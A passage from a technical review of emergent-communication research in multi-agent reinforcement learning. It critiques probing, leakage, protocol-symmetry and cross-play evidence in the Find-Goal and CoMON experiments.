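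Lo and colleagues also compared messages about a goal at [1, 1] with messages about goals at [5, 5], [9, 9] and [13, 13]. For contrastive agents, similarity fell as the distance grew, while autoencoding agents showed no such trend. If the messages were arbitrary episode codes, their similarity should not depend on distance. Walls might explain why messages about [1, 1] and [13, 13] differ, since these are opposite corners, but an agent that can see a goal at [5, 5] or [9, 9] cannot see the border, so it could not tell those two locations apart from its current view alone. The trend is therefore evidence that some information about position reached the messages, through coordinates or through partners, although with few episodes at each location it could also arise by chance.

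Leakage probably raised the scores of all four methods, but it probably doesn't fully explain the contrastive method's lead. The size of that lead without leakage is unknown. The reported standard deviations (1.7 points for contrastive messages) don't help estimate it, because repeating the test with the same kind of split would repeat any leakage.

### How researchers check a probe

Probes of language models have a similar problem. A probe may identify a word's part of speech from the vector the model produces for that word, but a flexible enough probe could also do this by recognising the word and memorising its part of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe could do by memorising. They gave each distinct word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict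 these labels. Random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They found that linear probes and probes with a hidden layer had similar accuracy on parts of speech. But the probes with a hidden layer were much better at the control task, so their selectivity was lower and their high accuracy on parts of speech was weaker evidence about the vectors.

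In Find-Goal, a researcher would randomly assign one of five labels to each episode, rather than to each word, and attach that label to all the episode's messages. They would then train the location probe to predict the label under the original random split. Chance accuracy would still be 20%. If the probe scored 85% on random labels and 91% on real ones, its selectivity would be only 6 points.

However, a high control score would not prove that the location score came from leakage. If messages gave the goal's exact square, the probe could recognise most episodes by their goal squares and memorise the random labels that way. The control task measures how easily a probe can identify episodes, but finding out whether the probe does so from the goal's location or from the obstacles around it requires new episodes.

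Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how efficiently a probe can learn instead of only how accurate it becomes. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the messages, while only the sender knows the correct regions. With no help from the messages, sending 1,000 region labels takes 1,000 × log₂ 5 ≈ 2,322 bits. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a first block of labels at this cost. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, and then retrain on everything sent so far. With block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S, the total is

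L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | messages in block i + 1)

where K is the number of classes and p_θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A simple rule that covers all episodes shortens the later blocks early on. A list of 30 special cases takes longer to learn, so it costs more bits even if the probe's final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov found that this measure separated real labels from random ones, and trained networks from untrained ones, in cases where accuracy barely did.

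For Find-Goal, each block would have to consist of whole episodes. If every block mixed messages from all 30 episodes, the probe could memorise the episodes from the first few blocks and compress the remaining blocks almost perfectly.

A different question is how much information a particular kind of reader can use. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear ones:

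I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can reach with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. Unlike mutual information, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) can grow when a network processes its input, for example when an agent converts its view and coordinates into a clear region code.

This definition supports using a two-layer probe in Find-Goal, since receivers have the same kind of network. But usable information is an average over the whole population of episodes. An estimate based on many messages from 30 episodes can be far too high, because messages from the same episode are not independent.

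Belinkov's review of probing draws a related distinction between a task and the dataset used to represent it. Here the task is to predict the region of any goal, and the dataset contains messages from only 30 episodes. Some researchers who probe agents' messages already account for this difference. Kashyap and colleagues, for example, split their robot-arm recordings by episode.

### What the drop from two layers to one shows

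The probe's location score fell for every method when the probe had one layer instead of two, by 12 points for contrastive messages, 16 for DIAL, 25 for positive listening and 28 for autoencoding. A linear probe therefore can't extract everything a two-layer probe uses, but the extra accuracy could have come from either a real but complicated location code or memorised episodes.

Both explanations are plausible. A code could represent location accurately but bend back on itself, so that no flat boundary separates the middle from the corners. A second layer also makes memorising easier. If the hidden layer has 32 units, the default size in the paper, the two-layer probe has 325 adjustable weights, compared with 25 for the linear one. We would expect the large drops for autoencoding and positive listening if the bigger probe had memorised views, but a code that bends back on itself would also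 produce them.

The contrastive method's smaller drop suggests that its messages do encode location, for the reason given above. It doesn't rule out leakage, because even a linear probe can score higher when it is trained and tested on the same episodes. Splitting the data by episode would prevent memorisation from raising the score, whereas limiting the probe's size only makes memorising harder.

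### A re-test

A researcher with the trained agents could settle most of this without training new ones, starting by recording many more episodes. A 70/30 split of 30 episodes leaves only nine for testing. If all the messages in an episode tend to be right or wrong together, a score of 90% on nine episodes has a standard error of about 10 points. With 1,000 episodes, the test set would have 300 and the standard error would be under 2 points.

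For each message, the researcher would save the sender's view, its position, the messages it had received, and the number of the episode. The tests would then be:

1. Train the one-layer and two-layer probes twice, once with the original random split and once with whole episodes held out. To match the original conditions, repeat the random split on sets of 30 episodes.
2. Assign each episode a random label and repeat both splits. Under the episode split, the score should be about 20%, and a higher one would point to a mistake in the procedure.
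3. Probe the raw three-by-three view with a larger network, with and without the sender's coordinates, holding out whole episodes.
4. Replay the recorded observations through an untrained message network and probe its output.
5. Replay them through the trained network with the received messages replaced by zeros, then by messages from other episodes, and train a new probe each time.

Replaying recorded observations matters in the last two tests because, if the agents moved freely, changing their messages would also change where they went and what they saw.

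| Main source of the score | Messages, episodes held out | Raw view, episodes held out | Received messages replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walls and direction | About the same as for the random split | As high as for messages | No change |
| Coordinates | Still high | Low, but high with coordinates added | No change |
| Partners' messages | Still high | Low | Large drop |
| Episode leakage | Large drop | Low | No further drop |

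Comparison with the untrained network shows how much of the score comes from training. If the untrained network scored as well as the trained one on held-out episodes, the location information would simply have passed through from the inputs, as the box's position did in the robot-arm experiment.

Messages sent from the goal's own square with no wall in view would be especially informative, provided that agents keep sending messages after they arrive. That view has no cue to absolute location. With equal numbers of messages from each region and whole episodes held out, the probe should score 20% on messages that depend only on the view. A score well above this would mean that coordinates or partners' messages had reached the message head.

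Holding out episodes might also lower the two methods' scores by different amounts. If the autoencoding score fell from 76% to 35% but the contrastive score only from 91% to 80%, leakage would have hidden most of the contrastive method's advantage. If both fell to about 35%, the original 15-point gap would reflect how easily the probe could recognise episodes, and would not be evidence that contrastive agents had learned where the goal was.

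## Find-Goal: do the agents use similar messages for the same thing?

A probe can find the goal's region in a team's messages even if each agent expresses it differently, because the probe can learn several codes at once. Lo and colleagues therefore also tested whether different agents send similar messages for the same thing. They compared the agents' messages for identical observations, then for goals in different places. They also put agents from separate training runs in one team.

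### Protocol symmetry

The idea of a symmetric protocol comes from *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019). In its game, two agents each see a random half of an image, exchange binary messages, and then choose which of ten captions describes the whole image. They succeed only if both choose correctly. The paper used behaviour to test whether two agents shared a language, by having each agent play with itself. An agent that understands the kind of message it sends should do as well with itself as with its partner.

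Two agents that had trained together often succeeded, but when either was paired with a copy of itself, its success rate fell to 10%, the chance level. Each agent had developed its own code, which its partner had learned to read. When three or more agents trained together, they did as well with copies of themselves as with one another.

Lo and colleagues turned this into a comparison of the messages themselves. They replay an episode, give agent i the observations that agent j had, and compare what i sends with what j sends:

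symmetry = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/N) Σᵢ (1/(N−1)) Σⱼ cos( Ψᵢ(oⱼ(t)), Ψⱼ(oⱼ(t)) )

Here T is the set of time steps, N is the number of agents, and j runs over every agent except i. With three agents, each time step contributes six comparisons. A score of 1 means that, for the same observation, all the agents' messages point in the same direction.

| Protocol symmetry | DIAL | Positive listening | Autoencoding | Contrastive |
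| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predator-Prey | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Find-Goal | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Traffic-Junction | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Contrastive agents had the highest score in all three environments. Lo and colleagues conclude that contrastive training gives a team one common protocol, while autoencoding leads to several. They suggest that a common protocol may help explain the contrastive teams' better performance, since each agent has only one protocol to learn.

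Unlike the behavioural test, the cosine version of symmetry doesn't penalise constant messages. In the caption game, an agent that always sends the same message can't help its partner, so it fails even when paired with itself. But if every agent in Find-Goal always sent (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7), their symmetry would be a perfect 1 even though their messages carried no information. A symmetry score therefore needs a measure of informativeness beside it. In Find-Goal, probes correctly classified whether the goal was in view from contrastive messages about 98% of the time, so those messages were far from constant. Lo and colleagues did not probe messages from the other two environments, where symmetry was even higher. The contrastive loss discourages constant messages, but agents without communication did well on Traffic-Junction, so messages there could carry little useful information despite a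 symmetry of 0.98.

A low score is just as hard to interpret, because agents can use messages from partners that have different codes. Suppose agent A sends (1, 0, 0, 0) when the goal is on its left and (0, 1, 0, 0) when the goal is on its right, while agent B does the opposite. Their symmetry on these views is 0. In Lo and colleagues' network, each receiver gets its partners' messages joined end to end, presumably always in the same order, so it can learn one code for the first four numbers and another for the next four. This may be why DIAL and positive listening scored so low with three or more agents in a team, even though that number was enough for a shared language in the caption game. In that game, an agent plays with one partner at a time and receives every partner's messages through the same input.

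In an earlier attempt to measure a common language, Lo and Sengupta clustered the messages from seven episodes of the pursuit task and calculated a silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters overlap less. Contrastive messages formed fewer, cleaner clusters than autoencoded ones. But the silhouette has a different weakness, because agents A and B could use the same two clusters with opposite meanings and still get an excellent score. Protocol symmetry improves on this by comparing messages for the same observation.

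### What unrelated messages would score

Lo and colleagues give no chance level for protocol symmetry, but we can estimate one from the message format. Each message consists of four sigmoid outputs, which lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose two agents' messages are unrelated, and every number in them is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The product of two such numbers averages 1/4, so the dot product of two messages averages 4 × 1/4 = 1. The square of one such number averages 1/3, so the squared length of a message averages 4/3. This suggests a typical similarity of

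1 / (4/3) = 3/4

The average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages, and calculating the average of the ratio directly for four numbers gives 0.78. If the outputs are instead nearly binary, with each number equally likely to be close to 0 or close to 1, the squared length averages 2 and the estimate falls to 1/2. The direct calculation then gives 0.51, leaving out messages in which all four numbers are close to 0.

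More generally, if the numbers have mean μ and variance σ², unrelated messages have a similarity of roughly

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

The less the numbers vary around their mean, the closer this value is to 1. For numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, it is about 0.99. An untrained team could easily produce such numbers, since a sigmoid function outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. Its messages would all be close to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and its symmetry would be nearly perfect before the agents had learned anything.

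The Find-Goal scores look different after correcting for chance. The table below shows them rescaled with (score − chance)/(1 − chance), so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical messages.

| Assumed outputs | Chance | DIAL (0.50) | Autoencoding (0.85) | Contrastive (0.92) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly binary | 0.51 | at chance | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | below chance | 0.32 | 0.64 |
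| Mostly from 0.2 to 0.8 | about 0.9 | below chance | below chance | about 0.2 |

DIAL's score of 0.50 and positive listening's 0.49 are what one would expect from agents with unrelated, nearly binary protocols, so they don't mean that the agents half agree.

Autoencoding's score of 0.85 may also be mostly chance. Autoencoding agents train their encoders separately, so nothing in training makes their codes similar. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) describe how networks can develop incompatible internal codes for the same data even when only their random starting weights differ. Unless the agents started from identical weights, 0.85 is a plausible score for unrelated protocols with this kind of output.

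The chance level of 0.85 may not apply to contrastive messages. The contrastive loss pushes messages from different episodes apart in angle, so two randomly chosen contrastive messages are probably less similar than two autoencoded ones. If so, the contrastive agents agree more than the raw lead of 0.07 suggests.

Agents can score high on similarity even when they completely disagree about what their messages mean. Suppose agent A sends (0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7) for "goal on the left" and (0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7) for "goal on the right", and agent B uses the same two messages the other way round. For either observation, the two agents' messages have a dot product of 1.94, and each message has a squared length of 1.98. Their symmetry is therefore 1.94/1.98 ≈ 0.98, the same as the highest score in Lo and colleagues' table.

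### Measuring chance instead of assuming it

A researcher with the trained agents could measure the chance level of protocol symmetry, which compares two agents' messages for the same observation. They would repeat the calculation on mismatched observations, pairing agent i's message for one view with agent j's message for a view from another episode. If matched pairs average 0.92 and mismatched pairs 0.60, the agents largely agree on what to send for the same observation. If mismatched pairs average 0.90 instead, most of the score comes from the format of the messages. If every message were the same, both averages would be 1, which would show that the messages don't depend on the observation.

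Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, develop this into a general method for comparing neural networks. They shuffle which samples are paired, recalculate the similarity many times, and find a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

where s_obs is the measured similarity and s_max is the highest possible one. Calibration can overturn a result. Earlier researchers had reported that vision and language models become more alike as they grow, but much of that trend disappeared when Gröger and colleagues calibrated measures of overall structure. It survived for measures of which samples are close neighbours. They also warn that shuffling has to respect any grouping in the data. In Find-Goal, messages from one episode resemble one another, so a researcher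 should pair whole episodes with other episodes and not shuffle single messages.

Researchers who connect language models through vectors already use mismatched controls, in which the receiver gets a message about a different text. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) does this with Qwen and Gemma, and reports how far the receiver's output was from the output it would have given after reading the original text. For messages from Gemma to Qwen, this error was 0.227 with the right message and 0.513 with the mismatched one. From Qwen to Gemma, it was 1.864 with the right message and 6.344 with the mismatched one. The receiver's output therefore depended on the content of the particular message, which a similarity score alone cannot show.

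Another remedy is to subtract the average message before calculating the cosine. Raw cosine similarities are often high because all the vectors share a large common part. In *The False Resonance* (2026), a study of vectors that represent emotion in speech, random pairs of recordings had similarities between 0.92 and 0.98. The contrastive agents' symmetry scores fall in the same range. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), an analysis of research papers, the median similarity between two arbitrary papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010 after three corrections: subtracting the mean, removing the direction in which the vectors varied most, and putting every dimension on the same scale.

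For agents, it makes sense to subtract each agent's own average message. In the left-and-right example above, each agent's average is (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) if the two views are equally common. Subtracting it leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) for one agent and (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) for the other, and their similarity drops from 0.98 to −1. A constant message becomes all zeros, which has no direction, so the cosine is undefined and the researcher can't mistake it for agreement.

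### Messages about goals in different places

The other similarity measure is the goal-distance comparison. As the goal moved along the diagonal from [1, 1] to [5, 5], [9, 9] and [13, 13], contrastive messages grew less similar to those about the goal at [1, 1], but autoencoded messages did not. Lo and colleagues take this as further evidence that contrastive messages encode global locations.

The chance level matters less here, because a trend depends on differences between scores, not their absolute level. Comparing [5, 5] with [9, 9] is also a stricter test than the location probe. If the probe's middle region was the central five-by-five block, it contains both squares, so the probe didn't test for differences that fine.

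But the curve has only three points, and three unrelated numbers would fall in this order one time in six. It also lacks a natural starting point, the similarity between different messages sent with the goal at [1, 1]. Senders can see that goal from several squares, so their messages will vary even when the goal doesn't move. Without knowing how much they vary, we can't tell whether moving the goal to [5, 5] changed the messages a lot or hardly at all.

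A single diagonal also can't separate rows from columns, since both increase together. Messages that tracked only the goal's column, only its row, or only the sum of the two would all produce a falling curve. Messages that tracked the sum would even be identical for goals at [1, 13] and [7, 7], which are far apart. A researcher would have to compare goals all over the grid to show that messages reflect position in two dimensions. Topographic similarity summarizes this comparison in a single number by correlating distances between meanings with distances between messages.

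Published criticism of cosine similarity is another reason to be careful when comparing the methods. For one linear model, Steck and colleagues found a choice of scale that gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly zero. One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity. Contrastive agents are trained this way, since their loss is calculated from cosines, but autoencoding agents are not. Their decoder can use the length of a message as well as its direction, and can use a small change in one number as easily as a large change in another. A flat curve for autoencoding therefore doesn't prove that location is missing from the messages. The location probe scored well above chance on them, although memorised episodes may account for much of that.

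Cosine similarity also works badly when a few dimensions dominate. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 networks that turn text into vectors. Where the vectors varied about equally in all directions, no other measure beat cosine by a useful margin. Where most of the variation was in a few directions, measures based on the rank order of a vector's entries had a correlation with the correct similarity ratings about 0.05 higher than cosine's. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine regained most of the lost correlation.

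Text vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, so the size of this effect may not carry over to messages of four numbers. The problem could well be worse, because one number out of four can easily dominate. If one output ranged from 0 to 1 while the other three hardly varied, the goal-distance curve would mostly describe that one output. Comparing rank orders would help little, since four numbers have only 24 possible orders. Putting the four outputs on the same scale before comparing them would be a better check.

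### Agents from separate training runs

Protocol symmetry compares agents that trained together. A harder test, called cross-play, combines agents from separate training runs. For two agents, *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) defines the cross-play score of two joint policies π₁ and π₂ as

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

where J is the expected return and the superscripts show which of the two roles each agent takes. (Graesser and colleagues use the word differently, for agents playing with partners they trained with.)

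Lo and colleagues ran this test on Find-Goal and the pursuit task, with ten random seeds and ten episodes per seed. To mix two training methods in Find-Goal, they put two agents trained with the first method in a team with one trained with the second, and then did the reverse. The table gives the average episode length, which cannot exceed 512 steps.

| Find-Goal steps | Contrastive | Autoencoding | Positive listening | DIAL |
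| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 469 | 472 | 488 | 488 |
| Autoencoding | | 480 | 440 | 473 |
| Positive listening | | | 492 | 486 |
| DIAL | | | | 476 |

Even when contrastive agents were paired with contrastive partners from other runs, they took 469 steps on average. In a later comparison by Abouelyazid and Hammad, contrastive teams that had trained together needed about 175. If the mixed pairs also took 175 steps when they succeeded and ran to the step limit when they failed, they succeeded in only about one episode in eight.

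Lo and colleagues note that contrastive agents did better with one another than agents of any other single method did. The evidence for this is fairly good in the pursuit task, where they averaged −17.2 points, compared with −22.9 for DIAL, the next best, and the gap is about three times its standard error. In Find-Goal, they led DIAL by only 7 steps, about one standard error. The fastest combination was autoencoding with positive listening, at 440 steps. Those agents learned their messages in entirely different ways, so they probably didn't understand one another better than two contrastive agents did. Episode lengths in cross-play must also reflect other things, such as how well an agent searches when the messages it receives make no sense to it.

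Unfamiliar messages may be worse than no messages. A silent team can still find the goal by searching, but an agent that has learned to act on messages may go to the wrong place when a new partner's message resembles one its original partners used for something else. Repeating the cross-play episodes with all messages set to zero would help to show whether this happened.

A team can have high symmetry and still fail with agents from another team, because training fixes how messages relate to one another but not which message stands for what. Suppose every agent in a contrastive team reordered the four numbers in its messages in the same way, such as by swapping the first and third. Every cosine similarity would stay the same, and so would the contrastive loss, the symmetry score and the goal-distance curve. A probe trained on the reordered messages would do equally well, and receivers that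 had learned with them would act just as before. Four numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, so two training runs that otherwise learned the same protocol would have one chance in 24 of choosing the same order. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the general difficulty as finding which neurons in one network correspond to which in another.

Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, provides direct evidence that the similarity of messages within a group is a poor guide to whether other groups will understand them. Kim trained separate groups of agents to communicate by drawing. A sender draws an image with a few strokes, and a receiver picks the matching image out of ten. With images of handwritten digits and only one agent per group, which learned by communicating with itself, receivers understood senders from other groups 22.9% of the time, against a chance level of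 10%. With 256 agents per group, this rose to 89.8%. Members of small groups drew the same image in similar ways, but those ways were particular to their group. As groups grew, drawings of the same image became less alike within each group and more alike between groups.

Kim's agents communicated through drawings, which can resemble their subjects. This resemblance gives separate groups a reason to settle on the same code, and agents whose drawings showed more of it were easier for strangers to understand. Find-Goal agents lack this advantage because their messages are four numbers, which don't resemble a location such as the top-left corner of a grid.

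Another approach is to stop agents from relying on a fixed code. In *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (2024), Cope and Schoots trained agents on a simple naming game in which a teacher first shows a student which symbol goes with which observation, then uses a symbol to identify a hidden observation. In one version, they scrambled the symbols differently in every episode, so the student could succeed only by learning the new code. This improved communication with agents from other training runs. Find-Goal has no such teaching phase, so its agents would have to establish a code while they searched.

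Agents that start with a common language avoid much of the difficulty. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that wrote their strategies as computer programs. The programs achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners on two cooperation benchmarks. For Hanabi, a card game that depends on hints, the researchers also gave the models human players' conventions in plain English. This is good evidence that agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, but it doesn't show whether agents that invent their own messages can come to share them across training runs.

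### What a contrastive successor measures

Later contrastive methods do not necessarily test for a shared protocol more strictly. In Abouelyazid and Hammad's experiments, their method SCALE-COMM finished Find-Goal in about 120 steps, compared with 175 for Lo and colleagues' contrastive method and 215 for autoencoding. They examined the messages themselves in a warehouse task, with five measures:

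- R@1, a retrieval score for whether messages preserve the identity of a task (0.984);
- Temp@1, the consistency of messages over short periods (0.046);
- ProtoNMI, the match between clusters of messages and the true task categories (0.873);
- ProbeAcc, the accuracy of a linear probe (0.995);
- CKA(m, z), the similarity in structure between messages and the internal states behind them (0.999).

None of these compares different agents' messages for the same observation, and Abouelyazid and Hammad report no cross-play. The near-perfect CKA score is weak evidence of a common language. SCALE-COMM computes each message m from the agent's own internal state z by a linear map and then scales it to length 1, so m and z should have much the same structure whatever other agents do.

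Protocol symmetry would not be informative for SCALE-COMM because all its agents use one shared encoder, so two agents with the same observation automatically produce the same message and score 1. The shorter episodes also cannot show that agents understand one another's messages, because Abouelyazid and Hammad state that their agents do not explicitly pass messages at run time. The shared message space shapes what each agent learns during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own internal state and the tasks it faces.

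## A guide with a map and a navigator without one

It is unclear whether the Find-Goal agents received their own coordinates. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) describes a different experiment and specifies exactly what each of its two agents receives. The oracle has a map of a building but no body, while the navigator has a camera and must walk to a goal that may be out of sight.

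The oracle's messages described the goal's location relative to the navigator. They helped the navigator a great deal, but a probe for the goal's absolute location, like the one in Find-Goal, might find almost nothing in them.

### What each agent receives

The task, called CoMON, takes place in realistic 3D models of building interiors. Its goals are cylinders in eight colours. At each step the navigator moves forward 25 centimetres, turns 30 degrees left or right, or declares that it has found the goal. CoMON adds a partner to the single-agent task in *MultiON*, by Wani, Patel and colleagues. In that task, each goal is a walk of 2 to 20 metres from the last one, the agent has 2,500 steps, and the episode ends if the agent declares that it has found a goal when it is in the wrong place.

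The navigator receives a colour and depth image, the colour of its current goal and its own previous action. The oracle receives the navigator's position and heading, and a map showing walls, free space and goals. It does not receive the colour of the current goal.

The agents exchange two rounds of messages at every step. Both send an opening message at the same time, update their internal states, and then send a second one. I call the oracle's second message the reply because it can depend on the navigator's opening message.

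Patel and colleagues tested two kinds of channel:

- In the **continuous** channel, a message is a vector of two numbers.
- In the **structured** channel, a message is a set of probabilities, one for each word in a small vocabulary. The receiver has a learned vector for each word and averages these vectors, using the probabilities as weights.

With a vocabulary of two words, the probabilities p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, so a structured message has only one free number. Patel and colleagues also tried to train agents that send a single discrete word, but without success.

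### The program changes the frame of reference

The oracle's network always processes the map relative to the navigator, not in fixed coordinates. At every step, ordinary program code centres the map on the navigator, rotates it to match the navigator's heading, and cuts out a square of 45 by 45 cells. Each cell is 0.8 metres wide, so the square extends about 18 metres in every direction.

This code converts absolute locations into egocentric ones. If the goal is at (gₓ, gᵧ) and the navigator is at (pₓ, pᵧ), facing θ degrees clockwise from north, the goal's position relative to the navigator is

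right = (gₓ − pₓ) cos θ − (gᵧ − pᵧ) sin θ

ahead = (gₓ − pₓ) sin θ + (gᵧ − pᵧ) cos θ

Suppose the goal is six metres east of the navigator. If the navigator faces north, the goal is six metres to its right. If it faces east, the goal is six metres ahead, and if it faces west, six metres behind. The oracle doesn't have to learn any of this, because its input already includes the goal's relative position.

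Patel and colleagues also hid the navigator's position and heading from the oracle. The agents then learned neither the task nor a useful way to communicate. The researchers suggest that the oracle would have had to work out where the navigator was from messages about its camera images, which is difficult in itself.

Agents can learn to solve an easier version of that problem. In *Talk the Walk*, de Vries, Shuster and colleagues (2018) trained a "tourist" to send messages to a "guide" that had a map of 16 street corners in New York but did not know where the tourist was. After the tourist took three steps, the guide identified the tourist's corner about 70% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. But the tourist received the names of landmarks instead of images, and its movements were already given as compass directions. The guide's network also had a special layer for shifting the map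 according to the tourist's reported movements. Without that layer, accuracy levelled off at about 43%.

Giving agents a way to convert between frames of reference can greatly improve their communication. In *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, Steels and Loetzsch (2008) had physical robots invent words for the movement of a ball. When both robots used the same camera, they came to understand each other about 90% of the time. With separate cameras they stayed below 10%, since a ball rolling to one robot's left might be rolling to the other's right. Steels and Loetzsch then programmed the robots to work out how the scene looked from the partner's position, and success returned to 90%.

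### How much the messages help

Patel and colleagues trained the agents on episodes with three goals, which the navigator had to reach in order. They then tested the agents on 1,000 episodes of each length, in buildings not used in training.

| Share of goals found | One goal | Three goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator without an oracle | 56% | 26% |
| Random continuous messages | 59% | 28% |
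| Random structured messages | 50% | 24% |
| Learned continuous messages | 87% | 63% |
| Learned structured messages | 85% | 70% |
| One agent with both map and camera | 89% | 70% |

A navigator without help finds more than half of single goals because it has plenty of time to search. In Wani and colleagues' version, even an agent that moved at random found 26% if the program declared the goal found whenever the agent came close enough. Learned messages raised the one-goal score almost to that of a single agent with the map and also shortened the routes. Patel and colleagues weighted each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. On this measure, the navigator scored 35% alone, 60% with continuous messages and 67% with structured ones, compared with 74% for the agent with the map.

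The random continuous messages had the same mean and variance as the learned ones. This suggests that Patel and colleagues replaced the messages of trained agents at test time. If so, the fall from 87% to 59% is good evidence that the navigator relies on what the messages contain. The 3-point difference between random messages and no oracle could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

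### Probing the continuous messages

Patel and colleagues expected the navigator's opening message to give the colour of the goal. They recorded messages at every step of the 1,000 one-goal episodes, trained a linear probe on three-quarters of them and tested it on the rest. The probe identified the colour 69.7% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing among eight equally common colours.

They do not say whether they kept each episode's messages together when they split the data. But episode leakage is much less of a concern here than in Find-Goal, because a linear probe that predicts one of eight colours from two numbers has only 24 adjustable weights, far too few to memorise 1,000 episodes.

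The probe on the oracle's reply predicted the angle between the navigator's heading and the goal, in four 45-degree bins from straight ahead to directly behind, and was right 58% of the time. Patel and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, which assumes that the four bins are equally common. They report no balancing for this probe, and a navigator walking towards a goal will often have it in front. If the goal was in the front bin at half of all steps, the probe would score only 0.16 on a scale from 0 (always guessing the most common bin) to 1 (always right), compared with 0.44 if the bins were equally common.

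However, this probe may understate what the navigator learns. The bins ignore the difference between left and right because the reply was nearly the same for both. The oracle's opening message did distinguish them, with one number related to goals on the left and the other to goals on the right. A linear probe given only the opening message picked the correct direction out of eight 51% of the time. The oracle can send this information before it receives the goal's colour because these maps show only one goal. The navigator receives both messages at every step, but Patel and colleagues don't report a probe that combines them.

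### Predicting messages from the world

For the structured channel, Patel and colleagues reversed the test. They sorted messages into three symbols according to whether p₁ was below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the symbol in the oracle's reply from the goal's position relative to the navigator. It was right about 89% of the time. The three symbols corresponded to goals behind the navigator, close in front of it, and farther in front.

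According to the appendix, Patel and colleagues balanced the data before splitting it so that each symbol appeared equally often. The 89% therefore compares with a chance level of about 33%. Without balancing, an oracle that almost always sent the same symbol would be easy to predict, even though its messages carried almost no information.

*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) discusses the same two directions of prediction in brain research. A decoding model predicts the stimulus from the brain's response, while an encoding model predicts the response from the stimulus. For messages, decoding measures how much a reader can recover about the world, and encoding measures how consistently the sender follows a rule.

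The two can give very different scores for the same protocol. In the structured channel, the navigator used one symbol for red, white and black goals, and another for the other five colours. Predicting the symbol from the colour was almost 100% accurate. But someone who receives the symbol for red, white and black can do no better than guess among three colours, and the other symbol leaves five. If all eight colours are equally common, the best possible accuracy for predicting the colour is

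3/8 × 1/3 + 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/4

The mutual information between colour and symbol is the same in both directions, about 0.95 of the 3 bits needed to identify a colour. The accuracies differ because one test is a choice between two symbols and the other is a choice among eight colours.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose an oracle chose at random among four symbols whenever the goal was ahead, and never used them otherwise. A reader could always tell when the goal was ahead, but nobody could predict which of the four symbols the oracle would send.

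The tests ran in opposite directions and used different classifiers and different numbers of possible answers, so the 89% for structured messages and the 58% for continuous ones do not show that structured messages carry more information about direction.

Leakage is a bigger concern for the random forest than for the linear probes, because a forest can divide the space around the navigator into very small regions. If Patel and colleagues split the data by step, the forest could have learned patterns specific to one building, such as how the oracle responds to a particular wall. Kriegeskorte and Douglas similarly warn that a decoder that separates brain responses to one picture of a cat and one of a dog may have learned nothing about cats and dogs in general.

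### Episodes with two goals

When the map has two goals, the oracle needs the navigator's colour message to select which one to describe. Neither agent can work out the current goal's direction alone, because the navigator has the colour and the oracle has the positions. This is a case of pooling, although the program still does the change of frame.

The structured messages let Patel and colleagues check whether the oracle uses the colour. The navigator's symbol distinguishes a red goal from a blue one, but not two goals whose colours are both in the group of five. Of the 28 possible colour pairs, 15 (about 54%) contain colours from different groups.

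The random forest predicted the oracle's reply from the current goal's position 84% of the time when the symbol distinguished the goals, and 76% of the time when it did not. We would expect a drop if the oracle used the navigator's message, but this one is fairly small. One possible reason is that the agents exchange exact probabilities, which may convey some distinctions that are lost when researchers sort messages into three symbols. Another is that two goals may lie in the same direction.

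### Why a probe for absolute location could fail

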